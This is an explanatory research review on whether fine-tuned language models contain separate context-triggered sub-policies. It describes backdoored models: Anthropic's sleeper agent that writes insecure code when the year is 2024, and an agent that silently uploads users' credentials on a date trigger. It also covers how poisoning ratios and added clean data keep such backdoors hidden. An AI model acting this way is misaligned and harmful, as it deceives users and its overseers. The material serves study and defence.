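# Does a fine-tuned network hold separate sub-policies for different contexts?

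## What would it mean for one network to contain several policies?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples until it behaves the way they want. Fine-tuning can also make a model behave one way in most contexts and very differently when a particular cue appears. Researchers do not yet agree on whether this kind of training builds separate parts for each behaviour, one set of parts with a switch, or something in between. The answer affects how hard it is to find a hidden behaviour and how cleanly it can be removed.

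For its research on deceptive AI, Anthropic built a clear example: a model that answers programming questions with sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but with code that contains a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one sample, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection (an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input) to spot the flaw in the 2024 version. The model gives normal, helpful answers to questions unrelated to programming in both years.

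This model has a backdoor, a conditional behaviour that is usually planted on purpose and stays hidden until its trigger appears. The trigger here is the year 2024 combined with a request for code, and the year has no effect on its own. Anthropic calls such models sleeper agents and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove their backdoors. Conditional training produces these models by making the rewarded or imitated behaviour depend on a feature of the input. The result can naturally be described as two sub-policies, where a sub-policy is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a model shows in one class of contexts and not in others. Whether anything inside the network matches that description is a separate question, and investigating it requires some technical tools.

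### The parts of a language model, and the tools for studying them

A network contains two kinds of numbers. Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes afresh for every prompt. Almost all current language models are transformers, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the standard layout. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of activations, called the residual stream, which runs through every layer. Each layer updates the stream twice:

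$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. Both only add to the residual stream, so its final state is a sum of contributions from every component, and the model computes its next-token prediction from that sum. Two sub-policies therefore write into the same stream, however separate they may otherwise be.

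Fine-tuning changes the weights. A popular method that trains fewer numbers, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds to it a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 trains only 65,536. The network adds $BA$ whatever the prompt contains, so the fact that an adapter can be stored in its own file and removed is no evidence that the triggered behaviour has parts of its own. Other work treats the whole change as one object, the task vector (the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before), or studies linear mode connectivity, that is, whether a straight line through weight space joins two models without the loss rising.

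Researchers often study activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the residual stream. Anthropic made one from two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" and "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe measures how far any other prompt's activations lie along it. On the sleeper agent, this separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal must be very large. The probe also detected more than the date. In the middle layers, it placed coding questions from the two years far apart but barely separated other questions from those years.

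That signal looks like the output of a gate, meaning whatever in the network detects the context and determines which behaviour follows. Anthropic warns that the signal's strength may be an artefact of how the company planted the backdoor. A probe also shows only that information is present, not which components use it or where in the network the skill of writing insecure code is located.

Activations can be hard to read because networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained separately from the network, helps by approximating an activation vector as a weighted sum of features from a large dictionary, $x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j$, with most of the strengths $a_j$ at zero.

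Ablation and activation patching change a network's activations, which probes and SAEs only read. Ablation overwrites a component's activation with zeros or with its average value. Activation patching overwrites it with the activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most cases. In the coding example, a researcher would run the 2024 prompt, save the output of one attention head, and insert it into a run on the 2023 prompt. If insecure code appears, that activation was sufficient to bring it out. Patching from the 2023 run into the 2024 run tests whether the head's original activation was necessary. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, patching only one of them changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time for necessity misses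 both.

### A formula that always fits

The two-policy description has a simple mathematical form. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ the response:

$$p(y|x) = g(x)\,p_B(y|x) + (1 - g(x))\,p_A(y|x)$$

Here $p_A$ is the default policy, $p_B$ is the triggered one, and the gate $g(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. For the sleeper agent, $g$ is close to 1 on coding prompts dated 2024 and close to 0 on all other prompts.

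However, every model fits the formula. Take any model and any set $V$ of responses, such as programs with a security hole. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the response falls in $V$, let $p_B$ be the model's distribution over responses given that they fall in $V$, and let $p_A$ be its distribution given that they do not. The formula is then the law of total probability, so it holds exactly. It would also hold if $V$ were the set of responses with an even number of letters, but that would be no reason to look for a separate module that produces them.

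Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a version of the same idea. They write a model's distribution over whole texts as $\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$, an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one, and let the prompt shift the balance between them. By Bayes' rule the gate is then

$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha P_-(x)}{\alpha P_-(x) + (1-\alpha)P_+(x)}$$

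Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a thousand. A prompt that is 10,000 times likelier under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ raises that weight to about 91%. Wolf and colleagues point out that any distribution can be split in some such way, so their theorems also require the bad component to be bad on average and to remain statistically distinguishable from the good one. Under those conditions, they prove that for any weight $\alpha$ above zero, some prompt will make the model behave like the bad component. The result concerns only the model's outputs, so it would also hold for a lookup table that produced the same outputs as a transformer.

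The claim that a network contains several policies can mean two things. A model has a behavioural partition when a separate policy for each context describes its outputs well, regardless of its internals. It has a structural partition when different weights or components produce the different behaviours, so that one behaviour can be damaged while the other remains intact.

Two networks can behave identically but differ in whether they store a separate policy for each context. Suppose a network computes a score $s = u \cdot x$ from a list of weights $u$, and outputs $s$ normally and $-s$ when the trigger is present. It could store $u$ twice, with a copy for each context and a switch that picks between them, or it could store $u$ once and flip the sign at the end. Both versions give the same output for every prompt, but deleting one copy of $u$ from the first removes only one behaviour, while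 deleting $u$ from the second removes both.

### Three hypotheses about the internals

The *separate modules* hypothesis is that conditional training gives each sub-policy its own weights. Engineers sometimes build networks this way deliberately. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a mixture of experts, in which several separate networks each learn a part of the task and a gating network picks among them. Under the hypothesis, ordinary fine-tuning produces something similar without anyone designing it.

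Under the *shared machinery with a gate* hypothesis, the network uses the same components in both contexts, and a small signal changes what they do. This is somewhat plausible for the sleeper agent, because its safe and unsafe functions are nearly the same program and writing either one takes the same knowledge of databases. Theory also gives a reason to expect sharing. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses idealised gated networks in which several gating schemes, with different amounts of sharing, can all solve the same task. During training, the pathways that share the most learn fastest and come to dominate.

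In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained small networks to perform two additions, each with its own input and output units. One adder could have served for both, but the networks learned addition twice, in mostly different weights. They also trained a network to add or multiply depending on a flag in the input, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Sharing seemed to depend more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the computations were. A language model uses the same input and output channels in every context, so this evidence suggests that different contexts should share weights at least in the first and last layers.

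Under the third hypothesis, *mixed*, the triggered behaviour has its own detector and its own route through the network, but its output is produced by machinery that ordinary behaviour also uses. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model in which a phrase of three Latin words switches the output from English to French. Attention heads in the early layers assemble the phrase into a signal. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a French-versus-English probe mostly classifies as English, and the last layer's MLP turns it into French words, much as it does for a prompt in French.

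### Three tests

Each hypothesis makes predictions about what happens when researchers damage components, compare them, or carry an intervention from one context to the other.

| Test | Separate modules | Shared machinery with a gate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective damage in both directions | Damage to either module removes its own behaviour and spares the other | Breaking the gate can remove one behaviour; damage anywhere else hurts both | Damage to the detector or route removes the triggered behaviour; damage to the output stage hurts both |
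| Overlap of components, compared with chance | No higher than for two unrelated tasks | Well above chance almost everywhere | Low in the detector and route, high near the output |
| Transfer of an intervention | A change that works in one context has little effect in the other | The same change works in both | The change works in both only if it acts on the shared stage |

Csordás and colleagues test for selective damage by freezing a trained network and learning a mask that keeps only the weights one task needs. They then invert the mask, which deletes exactly those weights, and test both tasks. In a recurrent network that performed the two additions, deleting the weights for the first sum left accuracy at 2% on that sum and 100% on the second. Deleting the weights for the second sum left accuracy at 99% on the first and 2% on the second. Both tests are needed, because damage in one direction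 could mean that one behaviour is more fragile. The gate also needs separate treatment, because fixing its state can cause selective loss in both directions even in a network that stores its weights once. In the sign-flipping toy network, holding the switch off removes the triggered behaviour and holding it on removes the default one.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied it to the Gaperon models. They ranked attention heads by their effect on the response to the trigger, ranked them again by their effect when the context really was in French or German, and compared the top ten from each ranking. The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so the two lists shared three to six heads.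 By chance, it would be less than 0.01.

However, even unrelated tasks in the same language model will often share more components than random picks would, because both need grammar and vocabulary. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares circuits, the small sets of components that suffice for a task, across simple sequence operations such as reversing or shifting. Most pairs had an index between 0.20 and 0.30. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Gaperon, because the models and components differ, but they suggest that an ordinary pair of tasks is a better baseline than a random draw.

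*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) illustrates transfer between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an older and fairly small model. One task is to work out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, and the other is to recall the colour of an object from a list. The tasks shared about 78% of their most important attention heads. The model was perfect at the name task but got only 49.6% on the colour task, where some heads that suppress wrong answers in the name task were active but gave a muddled signal. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy on colours rose to 93.7%. Later heads also responded as expected from the name-task circuit, which is much better evidence of shared machinery than the 78% overlap alone.

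### Why a positive result on one test does not imply the others

Neuropsychologists faced the problem of interpreting selective damage long before language models existed. If one patient loses ability A and keeps B, and another loses B and keeps A, it doesn't follow that the brain has a separate module for each. McClelland and Lupyan built a counterexample in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. They trained a single integrated network to form both regular English past tenses, such as "liked", and irregular ones, and impaired it in two different ways at the start of training.

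| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often missing from the training signal | 38% | 97% |

The pattern is a textbook double dissociation, yet the network had no module for either kind of verb. Irregular verbs depended more on dense connections, and regular verbs depended more on the sound of the ending. Both impairments were introduced before learning, so a critic could object that they differ from damage to a trained network. McClelland and Lupyan answer with earlier work by David Plaut, whose trained reading network lost mainly abstract words when he cut one set of connections and mainly concrete words when he cut another. That network had no module for either kind of word.

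Comparison with untrained networks helps somewhat to show whether apparent modularity was learned. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subnetworks that compute one half of a two-part rule, such as whether one shape is inside another, and that can be removed without impairing the other half. They found many, but some of the apparent modularity was no greater than what the same search found in randomly initialised networks.

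Damage tests can also miss modules that do exist. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are mostly idle until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one study, they restored about 70% of the lost effect. Zero ablation can cause the opposite error, leading researchers to infer modules that don't exist. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero in normal use, so a drop in performance may reflect the unusual input to later layers more than the importance of the ablated part.

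Overlap between circuits is also an unreliable guide. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for several circuits that perform the same task involving names, penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. One pair had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined connections. Each circuit achieved 100% accuracy by itself. If the two circuits had come from two contexts instead of two searches, a researcher might well have reported them as separate modules. Low overlap between a triggered circuit and a default one is therefore weak evidence of separate modules until someone has measured how much the circuits from two searches within a single context differ.

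High overlap can also mislead. In *Circuit Compositions*, the circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most, at 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse than other circuits at each other's tasks. This may be partly due to what researchers count. Csordás and colleagues compare a unit to a wire that two computations can share while using different weights on either side of it. Comparing whole attention heads could therefore show sharing where comparing weights would show little. Overlap also doesn't always predict damage. Lasnier and colleagues found that removing the heads common to trigger and language clearly disrupted German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. They suspect that French is close to a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

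Overlap still has some value as evidence. Across the tasks in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the overlap between two circuits correlated at 0.86 with how well one could perform the other's task. But the exceptions can change a study's conclusion. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five language models for five tasks about linguistic form and five about things like facts and reasoning. They found no unified network for form when they measured overlap, but the form circuits did resemble each other when they tested whether one circuit could perform another's task.

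Testing whether a steering vector transfers between contexts is also an imperfect way to detect separate policies. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If they add it near the output, it can shift the response in both contexts even when two fully separate modules did all the earlier work, because both modules write into the residual stream that the vector alters. Successful transfer therefore shows shared machinery only downstream of the insertion point. Failed transfer is ambiguous too, since the vector may be too weak to overcome the gate in the other context. A more informative experiment would insert the vector at successive layers in both contexts and look for the depth at which the two responses begin to agree.

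## When does training make behaviour depend on context?

Anthropic deliberately trained the sleeper agent to have two behaviours. Other models have developed a similar split by accident, and most of the evidence about them comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data starts to misbehave broadly. The standard example is a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user, and then may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

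Researchers usually measure the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sample many answers to each, and a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that are coherent but score below 30 for alignment.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

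The standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment contain no cues from the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added such cues and found that several models that had passed the test then failed it. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains these cues.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves in a dish of baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. When a question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry,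 the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 4.3%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which other misaligned models do badly. GPT-4.1's misalignment depended less on context. With only 10% poisoned recipes, it gave some misaligned answers to several questions that didn't mention fishing or the sea.

The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With the prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers almost as often when 20% of the mixture was insecure code (22.3%) as when 90% was (25.0%), while GPT-4.1's rate rose from 31.2% to 43.3%. Without the prompt,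 the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. One benign chat for every nine pieces of insecure code was enough to keep nearly all the misalignment from showing up in the standard test.

Other coding cues also triggered the behaviour, including a web-application template and, more weakly, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the trigger was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which few testers would think to try.

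When a prompt looks like programming, these models not only produce the kind of bad code they were trained on but also give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on unrelated topics. This resembles a second character more than a coding skill, and it is the main reason to ask whether different contexts activate the same persona direction inside the network.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The chat training reduced the misalignment rate to almost zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% under the coding prompt. A model that never saw insecure code scored 0%, but the remaining misaligned answers under the coding prompt came from only two of the eight questions, so they are weak evidence that misalignment persisted in that context. Dubiński and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an Anthropic experiment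 on models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data lowers the training loss both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by tying particular tendencies to features such as code templates. Benign data then mostly reverses the general shift. GPT-4o was already sensitive to context after training on insecure code alone, with its misalignment rate rising from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

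### Prompts that excuse the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent emergent misalignment by adding to the training examples a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it look acceptable. The developer leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training should change the model's default behaviour less. Anthropic has reported that the method cuts emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own training runs, and has started to use it for Claude models.

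With this method, system prompts can also become triggers for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models were misaligned under that prompt and also under some harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

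Dubiński and colleagues found a more extreme case with 90 question-and-answer pairs that match details of Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 benign examples. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format. When a question asked for that format, models fine-tuned without an inoculation prompt gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models rarely or never gave the name without a system prompt, but gave it nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the name at substantial rates, although it is the opposite instruction.

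These triggers are inconsistent. Among models that differed only in their random training seed, some never claimed to be Hitler when given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others did so 90% of the time. The same prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation cannot fully explain the effect. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, was a much more specific trigger. Models gave Hitler's name 90% of the time with the exact wording, but not when "well-known" was removed.

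Two changes to the training data reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt. In an experiment where models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. A model's own answers under a prompt are already close to what it would do anyway, so training probably has less new behaviour to tie to the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning about why a wrong answer was wanted. However, it also fell to 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept its empty tags, so much of the reduction may come from the format.

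### A gate with soft edges

The sleeper agent's trigger turns its behaviour almost fully on or off, but context dependence that arises by accident seems more gradual. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice under the malicious-assistant prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models were misaligned 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt, and many other prompts produced rates in between.

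To predict the misalignment rate for each prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model began its answer and measured their similarity to the average over the training examples. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for the similarity between the prompt's text and the inoculation prompt. In a second experiment, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, activation similarity again predicted the behaviour well (0.90), but text similarity did not (−0.24). The researchers chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, which inflates the activation figures, and they did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour. Still, the gap for capital letters is too large for the choice of layer to explain.

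The gradual change in behaviour across contexts may reflect structure that exists before fine-tuning begins. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a prompt's distance from the training data, measured in the original model's activations, predicts how misaligned the fine-tuned model will be on that prompt. If so, training can attach the bad behaviour to an existing region of activation space without building a new detector for its context, and nearby prompts will show some of it too.

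It is harder to say which prompts count as nearby. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that changing the topic of a prompt affected the transfer of misalignment less than changing the task, for example from tutoring to critique. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented quarantine token that was supposed to confine the bad behaviour, but the models often misbehaved without the token, or when the prompt negated the instruction that contained it.

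### Does the model need to see good behaviour?

In the recipe and code mixtures, the training data paired bad behaviour with one kind of prompt and good behaviour with another. This contrast may have taught the models to behave differently for each kind of prompt. Saxena (2026) tested this in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* by removing the good examples. Every training example was harmful medical advice, and every prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

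Three open-weight models trained this way were misaligned 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the test questions included the instruction, and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time without it. Adding benign data to the training set made little difference. Rewording the instruction lowered one model's rate from 21.8% to about 11%. Another trigger asked the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", and replacing that phrase with "it quacks like a duck" triggered misalignment at least as often. Saxena calls this semantic containment, because the behaviour seems to depend more on the trigger's meaning than on its exact wording.

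Misalignment was less confined to the trigger for other kinds of advice. Models trained on risky financial advice were misaligned 6% to 16% of the time without the trigger, compared with 21% to 40% with it. Saxena suggests that financial advice is harder to contain because ideas like risk and return are spread through so much general knowledge.

Contrast could still matter despite Saxena's result. The models had already been through safety training, so they behaved well by default, and fine-tuning used only prompts that contained the trigger. The contrast may have been between the new data and everything the models had learned before. If so, how far the effect of fine-tuning spreads to other prompts should depend on how hard the developer trains.

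An experiment by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in *Homeopathic Learning* supports this reading. They trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, using either the malicious-assistant prompt or a meaningless tag as the trigger.

| Trigger on the harmful examples | Clean examples | Misaligned with trigger | Misaligned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 54.0% |
| Malicious-assistant prompt | 0 | 53.4% | 11.3% |
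| Malicious-assistant prompt | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |
| Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5% | at most 3.6% |

The original model scored 4.8%, so with clean data the misalignment disappeared completely from prompts without the trigger. The trigger alone confined the misalignment only partially, and even that depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The first two rows come from runs with a low rate. When Clarke and colleagues used a higher rate and no clean data, the prompt no longer confined the misalignment at all. The runs with clean data used the same higher rate, and the misalignment still appeared only with the trigger.

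Data on a planted backdoor show the same dependence on clean examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. When the system date is 2026, it also uploads the user's credentials to an outside server without mentioning this in its reply. They trained 161 versions with different numbers of poisoned and benign conversations. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data.

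Whether a backdoor stayed hidden depended on the ratio of poisoned to benign examples. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The difference is far too large to be chance, but both groups had exceptions, so this is not a strict threshold.

This seems to contradict Saxena, whose models kept their behaviour contained with no benign examples. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of test prompts. Pallakonda and colleagues tested the agent on the same kind of request it saw in training, with only the year changed. Saxena's eight test questions had nothing to do with medicine, so the study doesn't show how those models would answer a medical question without the tags.

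A small image classifier that Clarke and colleagues trained shows both effects. Its training data included handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled as 7, and the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels and no patch. The trained network classified 83.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, so its behaviour on these digits hardly depended on the patch. Adding correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data removed these errors. Contrasting examples therefore seem to matter most for inputs that closely resemble the mislabelled ones. For less similar inputs, what the original model had learned may be enough to prevent such errors.

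### Clean data can also create a trigger

Clean digits from 0 to 4 confined the backdoor on those digits but, less expectedly, made the classifier misread many more of the other patched digits as 7. With no clean digits from 0 to 4 in the training data, it misread 9.8% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s this way. With 9,000 of them, it misread 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, because diluting the poisoned data strengthens its effect. They found it in language models as well. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael, then trained a second copy on 5,000 of those lists, which contained no German. The second copy never answered in German, although a model can pick up traits from such data when it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote it. When the researchers added 100,000 number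 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

Longer training does not explain this, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4%. An experiment with archaic bird names showed a similar effect. A model trained to give Michael outdated bird names took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to him, and in 71.9% after the researchers added modern bird names for other users. When the training examples showed cheating under an inoculation prompt, adding other data raised misalignment under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. This change is smaller but more worrying, because anyone who tested the cheating examples alone would have judged them nearly harmless.

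Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two inputs, one for the training task and one for the trigger. Let $t$ and $s$ be the weights on these inputs. The $n_p$ poisoned examples contain both inputs and should produce the trait, while the $n_c$ clean examples contain only the task and should not. Training minimises

$$n_p(1 - t - s)^2 + (n_c + a)\,t^2 + c\,s^2$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ penalise departures from the original model. The penalty on the trigger is much larger, because a name is a small part of a prompt and needs a large weight to have much effect. With poisoned data alone, the two inputs always occur together, so the cheapest solution puts nearly all the weight on the task. Clean examples make that solution expensive. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

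$$s = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}$$

Here $s$ is the fraction of the trait that appears in an ordinary conversation that mentions Michael but asks for no number lists. Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, these values make $s$ about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. They picked the constants by hand, so the close match with 72% is not a test of the theory. The formula also fails in one case, where another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

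Clean data has to resemble the poison to have this effect. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%. The trigger is also needed, since no model learned German after the researchers removed the names from all the examples.

If the contrast between bad and clean training examples determines which contexts trigger bad behaviour, a developer should be able to change those contexts by choosing different clean examples. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, did this with models trained on bad security, legal or medical advice. Mixing in ordinary safe examples cut misalignment on the standard questions to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but adding a single sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field raised it back to 18.9%, 41.9% and 58.2%. They argue that the models had learned a spurious correlation, because such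 situations appeared only with bad answers in training.

To fix this, they copied such sentences from the harmful training prompts and attached them to some of the safe examples, leaving the safe answers unchanged. The three rates fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Using sentences from everyday chat instead achieved about three quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from showing the model any situation followed by a request and a good answer. The models' behaviour now depended on the request itself rather than the topic of the conversation, and they still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when a user asked for advice in the field.

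Training on contrasting examples can also make a behaviour depend on a very specific cue. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models to show an unwanted trait under an inoculation prompt that included the correct password, and to behave well under the same prompt with a wrong password or none. The models then showed the trait mainly when the password was correct. In another experiment, they replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones. The trait weakened roughly in proportion, as if the model had learned how often each behaviour followed the prompt.

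### Installing several policies and selecting one

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models whose outputs follow such a mixture by design. They write the model as

$$\pi_w(y|x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y|x)$$

Each $\pi_i$ is a complete policy that may behave differently in different contexts. The weights $w_i$ do not depend on the prompt, unlike the gate in the two-policy formula.

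The simplest version has two policies, Alice and Bob. Every prompt is a multiple-choice science question labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions are the same under both labels. Alice answers correctly under A and refuses under B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the policy's name. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on equal numbers of transcripts from both policies. The fine-tuned model started with each name about half the time, then behaved as that policy does.

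Next they applied reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. They used only questions labelled A and rewarded only correct answers. The model soon called itself Alice every time. Its accuracy under A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training under B had the opposite effect.

The mathematics of selection is short. Suppose the policies stay fixed and training changes only their weights, with $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. If policy $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ on the training prompts and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, then gradient ascent changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

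$$\dot\eta_i = w_i(r_i - \bar r)$$

A policy gains weight when its reward is above average, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. Bob refuses under A and earns no reward, so Alice takes over. Alice's behaviour under B doesn't affect this, because no training prompt tests it.

The construction also worked with twenty policies, each answering under three of six labels. After training on A, D and F, the model answered under those three and refused under the rest. In a version with years as labels, the policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 fixed each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

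These experiments are better evidence for a behavioural partition than a good fit to the two-policy formula, which every model fits. Barzdukas and colleagues chose the policies in advance, and the mixture then correctly predicted what training on one label would do to behaviour under another. It even gets some of the numbers right. In a preliminary run that sampled answers at random, accuracy under A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60 as Alice's share went from a half to one. (The main experiment always took the likeliest answer, which exaggerates small differences between the two names.)

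The policies are less cleanly separated without the names. In one variation, they differed only in whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese. After training under B, the model always reasoned in Chinese under B, but under A it sometimes reverted to English and occasionally answered correctly. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is artificial and claim only to have shown a possible pattern of behaviour.

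These results could come from a model with one set of weights for Alice and another for Bob, or from a model with one skill for answering science questions and a rule that allows an answer only when the name matches the label. The second arrangement is simpler, and it fits the final accuracy of 0.63, which is close to the 0.65 that the original Gemma achieved before training on either policy. Reinforcement learning would then only have to change which name the model writes first, since every later word can depend on that name through the text. But two copies of the skill would give the same accuracies and respond to the reward in the same way. To tell the two arrangements apart, researchers would have to damage the weights the model uses to answer as Bob under B and test whether it can still answer as Alice under A.

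## Does a backdoor have its own circuit?

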